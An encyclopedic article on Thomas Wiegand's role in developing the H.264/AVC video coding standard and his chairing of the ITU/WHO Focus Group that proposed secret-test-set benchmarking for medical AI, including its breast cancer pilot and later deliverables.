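# Thomas Wiegand's work on video coding standards and on the evaluation of AI for health

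## Wiegand's posts and how the H.264/AVC video standard was made

Thomas Wiegand is a German electrical engineer who works on video compression, which means encoding video in as few bits as possible. He is a professor at the Technical University of Berlin, and the biography hosted by the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin lists him as joint head of the institute. He co-chaired the committee that wrote H.264/AVC, a video compression standard completed in 2003, and edited its text. Broadcasters, phone makers and internet video services adopted the standard. From 2018 to 2023 he also chaired the ITU/WHO Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, which aimed to create a common procedure for evaluating medical AI.

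### The standards bodies

H.264/AVC has a double name because two organizations publish it. One is ITU-T, the standardization sector of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. ITU-T divides its work among study groups, each of which covers a broad subject and splits it into numbered "Questions". A rapporteur runs each Question by calling and chairing its meetings, steering the experts towards a text they can agree on, and reporting back to the study group. The study group and the member states decide whether to adopt the text. An adopted ITU-T standard is called a Recommendation, and it is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

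Study Group 16 (SG16) handled multimedia, and its work is now in Study Group 21. The SG16 Question on video compression is informally called the Video Coding Experts Group (VCEG). Its counterpart, the Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), sets media coding standards under two other bodies, ISO and IEC. In the name H.264/AVC, "H.264" is ITU-T's label and "AVC" (Advanced Video Coding) is MPEG's.

A Focus Group is a temporary ITU-T body open to people from outside ITU-T's membership. It prepares material that a study group may later turn into standards, but it cannot issue standards itself. Its finished documents, called Deliverables, are only guidance. VCEG, by contrast, could develop a text into a Recommendation through its parent study group, as it did with H.264.

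### The posts

Wiegand began research on video compression in 1995 as a visiting scholar in Santa Barbara, received his doctorate from Erlangen-Nuremberg in 2000 and joined HHI the same year. The speakers' notes for a workshop on video coding (ITU, 2005) list the month of each appointment up to that point.

| From | Post | Who held the chair |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | Associate rapporteur of VCEG | Gary Sullivan (Microsoft), rapporteur |
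| December 2001 | Co-chair of the Joint Video Team (JVT) | Sullivan, with Ajay Luthra (Motorola) as the other co-chair |
| February 2002 | Editor of H.264/AVC | – |
| January 2005, until 2009 | Associate chair of MPEG Video | Jens-Rainer Ohm (RWTH Aachen) |

In each of the video groups, someone other than Wiegand was the senior officer, and Sullivan did at least as much as he did to manage the work on H.264. Much of the technical work credited to Wiegand came from a team. Fraunhofer HHI names two colleagues, Detlev Marpe and Heiko Schwarz. Marpe became an editor for the first extension of the standard (2003 to 2004), which served high-definition video, and Schwarz was an editor from the second extension onward. A third colleague, Karsten Sühring, coordinated the reference software.

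Sullivan and Ohm led the joint teams that produced H.264's successors, H.265 and H.266. Wiegand worked on both as associate rapporteur of VCEG and as one of many technical contributors. Fraunhofer HHI notes that the H.265 developers used, from the start, a method of encoder control that he had helped bring into video standards (described below as the encoder's rule).

Wiegand still holds his VCEG post. ITU's *Visual, audio and signal coding*, the work programme for 2025 to 2028, lists Sullivan as rapporteur and Wiegand and Yan Ye as associate rapporteurs. ITU's *Beyond VVC* invites proposals for a successor to H.266, with a first evaluation in January 2027 and a finished standard due by 2029. VCEG used recognizably the same procedure for H.264.

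### From a call for proposals to a standard

In early 1998 VCEG issued a call for proposals for a project with the working title H.26L. The project aimed to double the coding efficiency of any existing standard, halving the bit rate at a given picture quality, for a broad range of uses.

ITU's online report of the November 1998 meeting lists four responses. The Norwegian company Telenor proposed blocks of variable size, prediction from several earlier pictures, and a small integer transform on blocks of 4×4 samples. The University of Strathclyde and Nokia each sent one. The fourth came from Erlangen-Nuremberg and 8x8, a Californian firm for which Wiegand was then a consultant. ITU's *LIST OF DOCUMENTS FOR THE SIXTH MEETING* gives him as first author, with Eckehard Steinbach, Bernd Girod and Barry Andrews. The proposal combined "long-term memory", which lets the encoder predict from pictures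 further back than the last one, with affine motion, which lets a predicted block turn or stretch as well as shift. H.264 includes long-term memory but uses only plain shifts for motion.

VCEG met in Berlin in August 1999 with Sullivan in the chair (ITU, 1999) and adopted a first draft design that October. From then on, the experts shared one design, kept as both a written draft and working software. Anyone with an idea had to show what it added to that design, which was a narrower question than which of several complete systems was best and much easier to settle by experiment.

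MPEG was also looking for ways to compress video further, and it ran a comparison test in 2001. Wiegand's group produced the H.26L entries, and H.26L won. This account comes from *Contributions to video coding and to the development of the H.264/AVC standard*, the Eduard Rhein Stiftung's text for a 2010 award to Wiegand and Ohm. An HHI colleague wrote it, so its praise deserves some caution, but it is well documented that the two groups merged their efforts as a result of the test.

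VCEG and MPEG formed the Joint Video Team in Pattaya, Thailand, on the evening of 5 December 2001. They had met side by side for two days, and the new team continued working through the same proposals until 10:15 the next night, according to Sullivan, Wiegand and Luthra's *JVT 1st Meeting and VCEG 15th Meeting Draft Report*. The team adopted VCEG's current design, with three additions, as its first working draft. It also set up fourteen ad hoc groups to work on open problems, and Wiegand chaired two of them, one for the draft and software and one for prediction from multiple pictures.

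The team's minutes cover most proposals in a few lines, describing the change, how many bits it saved on the common test sequences, how much computation it required, and what the group thought of it. A scheme for coding the motion of a whole picture at once brought only minor gains, at low bit rates, and the group doubted that it was worth having. Someone suggested dropping the filter that smooths block edges, but the group decided to keep it unless further evidence turned up.

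The second meeting, held in Geneva in early 2002, shows the value of common test conditions most clearly. Marpe and co-authors proposed an improved version of CABAC, HHI's method for the last stage of compression, with savings of up to 5.2% on pictures coded on their own and up to 2.4% on pictures predicted from others. The proponents of a rival proposal reported savings of up to 5.72% overall, but they had not used the common conditions. According to the JVT's *2nd Meeting Report* (Sullivan, Wiegand and Luthra, 2002), the group only encouraged them to work further and moved to adopt Marpe's version.

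One weakness of the testing was that everybody had the test sequences, so a designer could fit a tool to them. The group noticed this at least once. When Gisle Bjøntegaard presented a coding method with savings of up to 9%, the group recorded "impressive gains" in its minutes but also noted that the test set had been used to design the code tables. It formed an ad hoc group, chaired by Bjøntegaard, to study the approach rather than reject it.

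Schäfer, Wiegand and Schwarz explain in the European Broadcasting Union's technical review of January 2003 that the JVT also asked the proponent of each adopted idea to provide an example encoding method that showed its benefit, and then to integrate the feature into the reference software. About 100 proposals from 20 companies entered the software this way. It became too slow to use in a product, and estimates based on it overstated the complexity of a real encoder about tenfold.

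Under the Pattaya schedule, the final text was due in December 2002, but the final draft dates from the seventh meeting in March 2003. *Draft ITU-T Recommendation and Final Draft International Standard of Joint Video Specification* (Wiegand and Sullivan, 2003) lists Wiegand and Sullivan as contacts. ITU-T approved the draft that May, and the ISO/IEC ballot closed in its favour in October.

### What the standard fixes

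H.264/AVC defines the format of the compressed stream (the bitstream) and the steps a decoder follows to turn it back into pictures. It does not specify how an encoder should produce the stream. According to the summary of the companion Recommendation on conformance testing (ITU, 2005), an encoder conforms if the streams it produces conform, and a decoder conforms to a given profile and level if it can properly decode every stream within their limits. A profile is a set of coding tools, and a level is a cap on things such as picture size and bit rate.

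The reason is that only the decoder has to be the same everywhere. If every receiver turns a given stream into the same pictures, a broadcaster can switch to a better encoder ten years later without viewers needing new televisions. Manufacturers can also make different trade-offs. Schäfer and colleagues mention an encoder from the company UB Video that ran at 49 frames per second on a 2002 laptop but used about 10% more bits than the slow reference software.

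Because of this freedom, conformance does not guarantee picture quality, and even an encoder that wastes half its bits can conform.

### How a picture becomes bits

The encoder cuts each picture into macroblocks of 16×16 samples and works through them in order, in four steps.

1. *Prediction.* The encoder guesses the content of a block from material that the decoder already has. It can extend the edges of neighbouring blocks in the same picture (for a 4×4 block there are nine ways to do so), or copy an area from an earlier decoded picture, shifted by a motion vector with an accuracy of a quarter of a sample. It can split the macroblock into pieces as small as 4×4, each with its own vector. Then it subtracts the guess from the original, and only the difference, the residual, goes on to the next step.
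2. *Transform.* The encoder rewrites each 4×4 block of the residual as sixteen coefficients that stand for patterns from smooth to finely detailed. In typical pictures a few coefficients carry most of the content. H.264 uses exact integer arithmetic here, so that all decoders get identical results; with earlier standards small rounding differences could build up between encoder and decoder.
3. *Quantization.* The encoder divides the coefficients by a step size and rounds them. With a step of 10, the values 43, −9, 4 and 1 become 4, −1, 0 and 0, and the decoder gets back 40, −10, 0 and 0. This is where detail is lost for good. There are 52 step sizes, each about 12.5% larger than the last, so six notches roughly double the step.
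4. *Entropy coding.* The encoder writes frequent values with short codes and rare ones with long codes, without further loss. CABAC, short for context-adaptive binary arithmetic coding, keeps adjusting its estimate of what is frequent from what it has just coded. Schäfer and colleagues put its advantage over the simpler alternative in the standard at 10 to 15% of the bit rate for television.

The encoder also contains a copy of the decoder, because it must predict from the same slightly degraded pictures that the receiver will have. A filter inside this prediction loop softens the visible edges between blocks.

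No single step accounts for the gain over older standards. Schäfer and colleagues attribute it to many small improvements that add up.

### The encoder's rule

With so many ways to code each block, the encoder needs a way to choose. Wiegand worked on this from 1995. The rule is to pick the option with the smallest value of

J = D + λR

where D is the distortion (usually the sum of squared differences between original and decoded samples), R is the number of bits, and λ, which is never negative, is the price of a bit in units of distortion.

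Suppose option A has D = 100 and R = 40, and option B has D = 60 and R = 70. At λ = 1, D + λR is 140 for A and 130 for B, so B is better. At λ = 2, the totals are 180 and 200, so A is better. B uses 30 more bits to remove 40 units of distortion, so the choice changes from B to A at λ = 40/30, or about 1.33.

The goal is the least distortion within a given bit budget, and a short argument shows why minimizing J achieves it for the budget used. Let the choice that minimizes J have distortion D\* and rate R\*. Any other choice satisfies D + λR ≥ D\* + λR\*, so D ≥ D\* + λ(R\* − R). If the other choice uses no more bits than R\*, the last term is zero or positive, and D cannot be below D\*. Each λ therefore gives the least distortion for the number of bits it uses, and the encoder can adjust λ until that number fits the budget.

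Because later blocks are predicted from earlier ones, applying the rule to each block separately doesn't guarantee the optimal total, as it would if blocks were independent. Practical encoders treat past decisions as fixed and ignore the effect on future blocks, and still get good results. The H.264 reference encoder sets λ from the quantizer setting QP using a formula found through experiment, λ = 0.85 × 2^((QP − 12)/3). Raising QP by 3, which makes quantization coarser, doubles the weight given to each bit.

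### How much better it was

The rule also made fair comparisons easier. If one codec has a cleverly controlled encoder and the other a naive one, a test measures the encoders as much as the standards. Schäfer and colleagues therefore gave all four codecs in their comparison the same kind of control. They coded eight clips in two small formats, among them Foreman, News, Bus, Flower Garden and Mobile and Calendar, all well known in the field. Their measure was PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score of how closely the decoded samples match the original. They then asked how many bits each codec needed for equal PSNR. H.264/AVC saved on average:

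- 64.46% against MPEG-2, the standard of digital television and DVD
- 48.80% against H.263, in a version with most of its optional tools
- 38.62% against MPEG-4 Visual, in its Advanced Simple profile

The 1998 call had asked for double the coding efficiency of any existing standard, which means a bit-rate saving of 50%. H.264 far exceeded that target against MPEG-2, just about reached it against H.263, and missed it against MPEG-4 Visual, where the factor is about 1.6. The three authors all worked at HHI, which had a good deal of its own technology in H.264. For the News clips, they also allowed H.263 and H.264 extra reference pictures to exploit a known repetition in the material. Neither point is likely to explain savings of this size.

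PSNR is only a proxy for the quality people see. In November and December 2003, after the standard had been approved, MPEG had viewers judge video coded with it in laboratories in Rome, Munich and Gaithersburg, Maryland. The material ranged from small clips for phones to high-definition video. In the small-format tests, viewers saw ten seconds of the original, then ten seconds of the coded version, and rated the second on a five-step scale from "Excellent" to "Bad". Fenimore, Baroncini and colleagues, in *Subjective testing methodology in MPEG video verification*, report a doubling of efficiency in about three fifths of the conditions. The testers used a rule of thumb to decide when two scores really differed. For the high-definition part, they checked it against a rank-based statistical test, and the two methods agreed in all 30 comparisons.

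TV Technology's *AVC tests completed by MPEG* gives another breakdown of the same results, with an improvement of 1.5 times or more in 66 of the 85 statistically conclusive cases and of four times or more in several. The viewers' judgments are the better evidence of the two, because they come from three laboratories and from people watching the video. They support the claim that AVC was "often twice as good", though the improvement was smaller in a sizeable minority of cases.

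### Patents and licensing

ITU also wrote in its 2005 notes that Wiegand "holds various international patents in this field". He was then co-chair of the team and editor of the text, and his institute had supplied several tools in the standard. Marpe chaired the ad hoc group on CABAC, which was largely his proposal. An engineer in that position could in principle favour technology on which he or his employer stands to earn royalties.

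Such overlaps are normal in standardization, since the people who understand a technology well enough to standardize it tend to be the ones who invented it. Standards bodies handle them with rules on disclosing and licensing patents. VCEG had guidelines for H.26L as early as January 2001. The minutes in ITU (2001) include an annex on collecting patent information during the work and on formal statements to the director of ITU's standardization bureau. Under the policy that ITU, ISO and IEC now share, a patent holder declares that it will license its patent free of charge, license it to everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or do neither. If the holder will do neither, the standard must exclude the patented technology.

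The JVT hoped to make the Baseline profile, the simplest version of H.264, free of royalties. At the Geneva meeting, Telenor and 8x8 signalled support. 8x8 then wrote that it would charge nothing for the baseline if all other patent holders did the same. Philips preferred the usual reasonable terms, which Sullivan and colleagues noted as the only identified obstacle. Under conditions like 8x8's, one holdout was enough to undo the arrangement. The free baseline did not come about, and makers of H.264 products have had to pay for licences, mostly through a patent pool. A pool's terms can harm a standard. Leonardo Chiariglione, who led MPEG for decades, writes in *Forty years of video compression* that MPEG-4 Visual suffered badly from a pool that imposed fees on content.

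The rules thus prevent a patent holder that has made a licensing declaration from shutting out competitors, so Schäfer and colleagues had grounds to call H.264 an open standard that any manufacturer could implement. The rules do much less to address the other concern, which is how technology is chosen for the standard. Testing was the safeguard there. HHI had to demonstrate its proposals' savings on the same sequences as everyone else, in front of competitors who had every reason to check the numbers.

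## The procedure proposed in 2018 for benchmarking health AI

The video experts settled disputes by running every proposal on the same clips under the same conditions. In 2018, medical AI had no test that all sides accepted. Many developers tested their systems only on their own data, so a hospital comparing two products would often see scores from different tests. Wiegand and his colleagues in the Focus Group proposed a common test, run by a neutral body on data that no developer had seen.

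### How the Focus Group arose

The idea came out of a session on health at the AI for Good Global Summit, an ITU conference, in May 2018. In his 2019 slides, *ITU/WHO Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health*, Wiegand says the two organizations became partners because WHO knew about health and ITU knew about information technology.

SG16, the parent committee of VCEG, created the Focus Group that July at a meeting in Ljubljana, for an initial term of two years. According to ITU's *Terms of Reference* (2018), SG16 was the natural parent because it already dealt with imaging and e-health. The group was to develop open benchmarks that could become international standards and, with WHO, a framework for assessing health AI.

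ITU's *Report of FG-AI4H Meeting A* (2018) records about 106 attendees at the group's first workshop and meeting, held at WHO headquarters in Geneva that September. Two of Wiegand's five vice-chairs, Ramesh Krishnamurthy and Sameer Pujari, came from WHO, and a third, Marcel Salathé, came from the Swiss university EPFL. The participants noticed early on that the engineers used "standardization" to mean a technical standard, while people in health often used it to mean a minimum level of accuracy.

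### Why developers' own tests were not enough

*Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (Salathé, Wiegand and Wenzel, 2018) begins with the difficulty of telling good medical AI from bad. Nobody can judge a neural network with billions of parameters by inspecting it, so buyers and regulators depend on tests.

Wenzel and Wiegand (2019) explain in *Towards International Standards for the Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Health* that a developer's own test can mislead the developer in several ways. Some test cases may have ended up in the training data. The developer may have selected cases that suit the system, perhaps unintentionally. Test and training images often come from the same machine, in which case a good score is little evidence of how the system would perform in another hospital. Companies also tend not to publish their methods or code, so outsiders cannot check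 their results. Scientific contests with a neutral referee existed, but they did too little to assess anything beyond raw performance, such as how a system handles noisy images.

### The six steps

Salathé and colleagues proposed the following procedure, built around a secret test set.

1. *Public data.* The Focus Group helps to create public data sets wherever it can, so that more developers are able to take part.
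2. *Model building.* Developers train their models on public data and on any private data they have. They know the exact task and the measure that will decide the score.
3. *Submission.* They hand in the trained model to a platform such as crowdAI, a website for machine-learning contests. The platform checks that the model is eligible, for instance that it keeps within limits on running time and memory.
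4. *Secret test.* The platform runs the model on data that subgroups of the Focus Group manage and keep secret.
5. *Results.* The developer gets the results back and can use them to improve the model.
6. *Comparison.* The platform ranks the models on a central leaderboard, or simply gives each a pass or a fail.

To justify its pass marks, the group planned to measure how well professionals in each medical field do on the same test data. It would then set one threshold for systems that advise a doctor and another for systems that act on their own, and define acceptable ways to fail, such as alerting a human when the system's confidence is low.

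In step 3, developers submit the model and not just its answers. If they received the test images, even without labels, they could label them by hand and submit those labels as the model's work. Participants at the first meeting discussed this risk in connection with a proposed benchmark on identifying snakes. According to the minutes, having several test sets is very useful, but submitting models is "the ultimate solution to cheating".

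### What the group left open

The Focus Group did not intend to standardize algorithms, medical data formats or hardware performance. An algorithm can stay undisclosed because the benchmark uses only its inputs and outputs. For example, a system might take in an image and return a diagnosis as a code from the International Classification of Diseases. Testers who have images with confirmed codes can then count how often the system's codes match. H.264 similarly specifies what a decoder does and leaves manufacturers free to design their own encoders.

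This lets companies enter without giving away trade secrets. It also means a score covers only the kinds of cases in the test set. Comparing codes is not enough to measure some of the qualities Salathé and colleagues were interested in, such as explainability. For that, the system would also have to supply an explanation, and somebody would have to decide how to grade it.

### What the two papers of 2019 added

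In March 2019 *The Lancet* published a comment by Wiegand, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), *WHO and ITU establish benchmarking process for artificial intelligence in health*, which brought the project to medical readers. All eight authors came from institutions with people in the group's leadership, including *The Lancet*, so the comment is an announcement and not an outside assessment. The accompanying notice, Fraunhofer HHI's *Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2019), calls for test data from different sources to check whether a system works across populations and healthcare systems. It also recommends giving the same task to a human expert, or to a human with AI assistance. The assisted case matters because the usefulness of a system that advises a doctor depends on the decisions they reach together.

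Wenzel and Wiegand were more exact about security. They wanted a trusted third party to run the model on a computer with no internet connection and to protect both the secret data and the model. Developers would get a few labelled examples for a trial run, but no part of the test set, even without labels.

They also proposed that a "topic group" for each medical field, including competing companies, would write a document specifying the task, the metrics, the test data and the expertise required of the people who label the data. Independent experts would review the document. The proposed benchmarking would complement established procedures. In Wiegand's 2019 slides, certification and clinical trials come after the benchmark.

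### The breast cancer pilot

The group first tried the procedure on 28 May 2019, on microscope images of breast cancer tissue. Frederick Klauschen's team at the Charité hospital in Berlin supplied the images, and Alexander Binder of the Singapore University of Technology and Design submitted an algorithm. The longer-term aim was to count tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, immune cells that have moved into a tumour. Their number helps doctors predict the course of the disease and choose a therapy, and pathologists normally estimate it by eye.

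The referee, HHI, set up a desktop computer to the developer's specifications and let him install the program over the internet. HHI then disconnected the machine, loaded the secret images, ran the program and compared the output with the pathologists' labels. The program had a true positive rate (tp) of 0.91 and a true negative rate (tn) of 0.88.

The labels were the consensus of two pathologists, according to Klauschen's *AI in cancer diagnostics* (2019). The score therefore measures agreement with two experts. The annotators could mark single cells, regions where at least 95% of the cells belonged to one class, or regions with no cells of a given class. How many experts should have to agree was an open question at the time, and ITU's *TDD update (TG-Histo)* (2022), the topic group's account of the pilot, still lists it as one.

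The algorithm classified each patch, a small piece cut from an image, as cancer or not cancer. The true positive (tp) rate is the share of cancer patches that it classified as cancer, and the true negative (tn) rate is the share of the other patches that it classified as not cancer. Both rates are shares of patches, not of patients or, strictly speaking, of cells.

Accounts of the test's size differ. Wiegand's January 2020 slides, on ITU's website, give 50 patients and about 10,000 annotations. Klauschen, speaking the day after the run, gave 86 patients and 258,000 annotations. The topic group reports 258,000 patches in 90 images, 80 of them for the secret set, while Wenzel, in *Towards International Standards for the Evaluation of AI for Health*, reports 232,000 patches in 80 images. The last two accounts are consistent, because 80/90 of 258,000 is about 229,000. The figure of 50 may come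 from an earlier stage, since the January 2019 plan called for 25 to 50 secret images. Wenzel also describes the task as detecting lymphocytes, but Klauschen and the topic group, who supplied the data, both say it was detecting cancer cells.

That plan, ITU's *Annotation of histopathology images and benchmarking of AI solutions* (2019), lists Binder as a contact alongside Klauschen, so the developer had a connection to the test. This didn't undermine the trial of the procedure, which showed that a referee could run someone else's model on hidden data and return a score. But the results of 0.91 and 0.88 are weak evidence about the algorithm.

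### How the make-up of the test set affects the score

Wenzel calls the two rates sensitivity and specificity, their usual names in medicine. It also matters to any user how likely the algorithm is to be right when it flags a patch, but these two rates alone don't determine that.

If 100 of 1,000 patches contain cancer, an algorithm with a sensitivity of 0.91 finds 91 of them. At a specificity of 0.88, it also flags 108 of the 900 healthy patches (12%), so only 91 of its 199 flags, or 46%, are right. If 500 of the 1,000 patches contain cancer, it finds 455 and wrongly flags 60, so 88% of its flags are right. The table adds a case in which cancer is rare.

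| Cancer patches per 1,000 | Found | Healthy patches flagged | Flags that are right | All patches classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 119 | 7% | 88% |
| 100 | 91 | 108 | 46% | 88% |
| 500 | 455 | 60 | 88% | 90% |

In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a share p of cancer patches, the share of flags that are right is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

This share is called precision. The algorithm is the same in all three rows and its overall accuracy barely changes, yet its flags go from mostly wrong to mostly right. If disease were much more common in a test set than in a clinic, the flags would look far more trustworthy in the test than they would be in the clinic. Klauschen listed precision among the pilot's measures, but the run's results included only the two rates.

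Sensitivity and specificity depend on which patches are in the set, though not on p. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags 5% of ordinary healthy patches and 40% of inflamed ones that look like tumour. If a fifth of the healthy patches are inflamed, its specificity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. If half are inflamed, it drops to about 0.78.

### Objections and the authors' answers

Whoever supplies the secret test data has seen the test, and the hospitals and companies with good data may well be developing AI themselves. Excluding them from the evaluation takes away a reason to contribute, but admitting them gives them an advantage. The participants at the first meeting noted "several dilemmas" and did not resolve them. In his 2018 slides, *ITU / WHO Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health*, Wiegand offered contributors recognition, since their data might become the reference set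 for a disease.

The procedure also required trust in whoever held the data and the models. The pilot's design had ITU staff storing the images and running the algorithms, but HHI, the chair's own institute, did both instead. Developers also worried about submitting their models, because someone who holds a model can train an imitation of it. The answer given at the first meeting was that the involvement of ITU and WHO would reassure them. The reputation of those organizations may have been enough for a pilot among colleagues, but a company with a valuable product would probably also want a contract and technical safeguards.

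Labelling medical data is expensive because, as Salathé and colleagues point out, it usually requires qualified specialists, whereas laypeople can label everyday photographs. The topic group responded with a common set of annotation rules, so that organizations could label their own images and pool them. It later planned a web tool for pathologists in different countries to label the same images. This would show where experts disagree, but it would also take more of their time.

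Unrepresentative data is the most serious of the problems, and Wenzel and Wiegand acknowledged it. They considered a test conclusive only if its data are realistic, representative and traceable to different sources. The pilot used images from one hospital, so it did not meet this standard. They expected later rounds to cover more regions. Medical benchmarks are no longer scarce. *InclusionMed* (2026) began with an inventory of 388 candidates published between May 2023 and September 2026. But each benchmark still has to match the patients for whom a hospital wants to use the system.

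Finally, if developers can keep submitting, they learn a little about the secret test set from each score and can keep whichever changes happen to raise it. In a large contest, luck can also decide the winner even when everyone submits only once. If 100 algorithms each classify 88% of cases correctly in the long run, with errors independent of one another, the best of them will typically get about 77 of 80 test cases right, or 96%, and will top the leaderboard without being better than the rest. The Health Care Blog's *AI competitions don't produce useful models* (2019), a critique of a contest on detecting brain haemorrhages, objected that a held-out test set "just isn't enough".

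Wenzel and Wiegand warned against such "leaderboard probing", but the six steps set no limit on submissions. An organizer could cap the number of submissions, or publish a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin. Larger test sets reduce the effect of chance, and new ones remove the advantage developers gained from earlier scores. However, specialists would have to label every added case.

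## What the Focus Group produced and what succeeded it

In the breast cancer pilot of May 2019, the Focus Group carried out its whole procedure for a single task. Its mandate covered health AI in general, and the group worked until 30 September 2023. By then it had written a great deal of guidance, but its software for running benchmarks was still a proof of concept.

Much of what follows comes from the group's final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health* (2025). Wiegand contributed to it, as did his HHI colleagues Eva Weicken and Markus Wenzel, and Marc Lecoultre, who led the software project. The report is therefore partly a self-assessment, so its criticism of the group's work is more credible than its praise.

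### How the group divided the work

Seven working groups wrote guidance for all kinds of health AI. They dealt with ethics, regulation, clinical evaluation, data handling, assessment methods, outreach and the Focus Group's own operations. Twenty-four topic groups each applied the general guidance to one medical use, such as screening for tuberculosis or predicting falls among older people. Officials from the German, Chinese and Indian regulators were vice-chairs of the working group on regulation, and ITU also lists an observer from the European Medicines Agency.

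The full Focus Group met 19 times. According to ITU, attendance ranged from 61 in Shanghai in April 2019 to 194 in New Delhi that November. All meetings from May 2020 to February 2022 were online because of the pandemic. The management team held weekly calls between meetings.

The budget was small for a project of this size. Wiegand's progress report to SG16 (ITU, 2021) lists a pledge of 274,000 Swiss francs from the Botnar Foundation and another of 150,000 US dollars from the FDA, the American regulator, for meetings on regulation. The Botnar money had paid for 31 trips by experts, mostly to meetings in Zanzibar, New Delhi and Brasilia. When the pandemic stopped travel, the group renegotiated the grant to cover software too. A second Botnar grant followed, but much of the work still depended on volunteers.

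Only 15 of the 24 topic groups got far enough to prepare a deliverable, and ITU archived the unfinished work of the other nine. Those nine included histopathology, which had run the breast cancer pilot, and snake identification, whose proposed benchmark had started the discussion about cheating at the first meeting. Wiegand had already written in 2021 that the topic groups were moving at different speeds, depending on how committed and available their experts were.

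### Symptom assessment

The topic group on symptom assessment closely resembled the arrangement behind H.264, in which competitors agreed on a common test. Ada Health and Healthily, two makers of symptom checkers, led the group. Their rivals Babylon and Buoy Health also took part (Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues, *Online Symptom Checkers*, 2022).

A symptom checker is an app that asks users what is wrong, then asks follow-up questions. It suggests possible causes and a next step, from self-care to going to the emergency department. ITU's reason for wanting a benchmark is that, without a standard, it is hard for WHO and governments to make such apps part of their health policies.

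These apps are harder to test than the program in the pilot. A referee can give an image classifier a file and compare the output with a label. A symptom checker chooses its next question based on the last answer, so someone has to act as the patient. The usual test case is a vignette, a short description of a patient's age, medical history and symptoms. If the app asks about something the vignette doesn't mention, the person typing has to make an assumption, so two people can get different advice from the same case.

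Painter and colleagues at Imperial College London describe several other difficulties. Clinicians write most of the vignettes, often as textbook cases and in words that patients would not use, and some of these clinicians work for the developer. The reference answers also come from clinicians, who disagree with one another. Some studies take the majority view, some take the most severe one, and others have the clinicians discuss each case until they agree. The apps also use different scales, so one may advise seeing a doctor "within 1 day" where another has only "within 48 hours".

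Their example is a patient with ear pain. The reference answer is to see a general practitioner within three weeks, but the app recommends seeing a pharmacist within one week. A test that requires an exact match counts this as an error, although the advice is probably safe and a sensible use of resources. They therefore suggest accepting a range of answers. They also suggest counting advice that is too cautious as well as advice that is not cautious enough, because otherwise an app could get a perfect safety score by sending everybody to hospital.

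Even a good benchmark would not measure what users do with the advice. In an evaluation of NHS Pathways, a British triage algorithm, about 30% of the people told to go to an emergency department did not go, while 10.8% went despite being told not to.

In October 2022, four years after the Focus Group's first meeting, Painter and colleagues concluded that there was still no standard way to evaluate symptom checkers. They mentioned the Focus Group's benchmark as still in development. When the Focus Group closed, ITU rated the topic group "mature", which means only that it had made enough progress to prepare its document. ITU's summary of that document describes "work towards the specification" of a benchmark, so the competitors were still defining their test after about five years.

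### Progress on other benchmarks

The eye disease group was building a benchmark for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It had registered on the test platform and run a practice contest with text predictions. It still had to test packaged models on images and obtain an undisclosed test set, the central parts of the six-step procedure. The disease outbreak group was still simulating its data when it submitted its document, and did not yet have legal clearance to share them. Both accounts come from ITU's summaries, and both groups were short of usable data.

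Other groups had only proposed benchmarks. The tuberculosis document sets out data requirements and performance measures for one. The document on point-of-care diagnostics (tests done where the patient is treated) outlines a plan for benchmarking AI that screens for cervical cancer.

In 2021 Wiegand announced a series of contests on diabetic retinopathy, skin disease, malaria and psychiatry, to run on two servers at ITU's headquarters. ITU later archived the psychiatry group.

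### The 36 deliverables

ITU concedes that "only 36" of the planned deliverables were complete at the end. They fall into these types:

| Type | Number | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | 1 | How the documents fit together |
| Ethics | 1 | Principles for the use of AI in health |
| Regulation | 3 | Regulatory concepts, existing principles for medical software, good practice for manufacturers and regulators |
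| Technical | 10 | Terms, system requirements, software life cycle, data (four documents), training, evaluation and testing (two) |
| Clinical evaluation and uses | 21 | Clinical evaluation, an overview of uses, 15 topic groups' documents, dentistry (three), COVID-19 |

The plan had general documents numbered 1 to 9, on subjects including adoption and scale-up. The finished list has no number 8 or 9.

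WHO also published two of the documents under its own name, the ethics guidance in 2021 and the regulatory considerations in 2023 (BioDiritto, *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*, 2025). ITU dates its editions of both to 2022.

The ethics guidance owes at least as much to WHO as to the Focus Group. WHO's Andreas Reis chaired the working group, and Fraunhofer HHI (2021) describes the text as the outcome of eighteen months of deliberation under WHO's auspices, among specialists in ethics, technology and law as well as health ministry experts. It endorses six principles:

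- protecting human autonomy
- promoting well-being, safety and the public interest
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- inclusiveness and equity
- AI that is responsive and sustainable

By 2025 WHO's online course on the subject had reached nearly 30,000 people. ITU presents the regulatory document as a discussion of key concepts, and expressly not as guidance, a regulatory framework or policy. A developer can learn from these two texts what a regulator may ask about, but would need a benchmark to find out how well a system performs.

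None of the Focus Group's 36 deliverables appears to have become an ITU-T Recommendation. The group submitted them all to SG16 to help it develop standards. In 2021 Wiegand expected that some would become technical papers and that the whole framework would have a specification. ITU's final report, which came out almost two years after the group closed, names no Recommendation based on the deliverables. In its foreword, Seizo Onoe, the director of ITU's standardization bureau, calls them "a blueprint for future standardization efforts".

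### The Open Code Initiative

In October 2020 the group began writing software for its procedure under the name Open Code Initiative. According to ITU's *FG-AI4H Open Code Initiative (OCI)*, companies do not want to share their data or their systems, so regulators cannot inspect either, and a common platform could act as a neutral arbiter between them. The initiative also aimed to turn each country's legal requirements into automated tests, so that companies would not have to start over in every market.

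More than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals worked on the platform. In its final form it has six packages:

- *Core* stores files and controls who has access.
- *Data acquisition and storage* brings in medical data and keeps track of patients' consent.
- *Annotation* organizes the experts who label the data.
- *Training* uses federated learning, in which a model learns from data in several places without the data leaving them.
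- *Evaluation* measures qualities such as bias, robustness and uncertainty, and adds questionnaires on ethics and governance.
- *Reporting* presents the results.

The original plan also included a prediction package, which would load the competing models and run them in parallel. The final list has no package of that name, though another may have taken over its function. Three topic groups (symptom assessment, falls and neurological disorders) connected their work to the platform, and ITU reports that this mostly improved the packages for collecting and labelling data.

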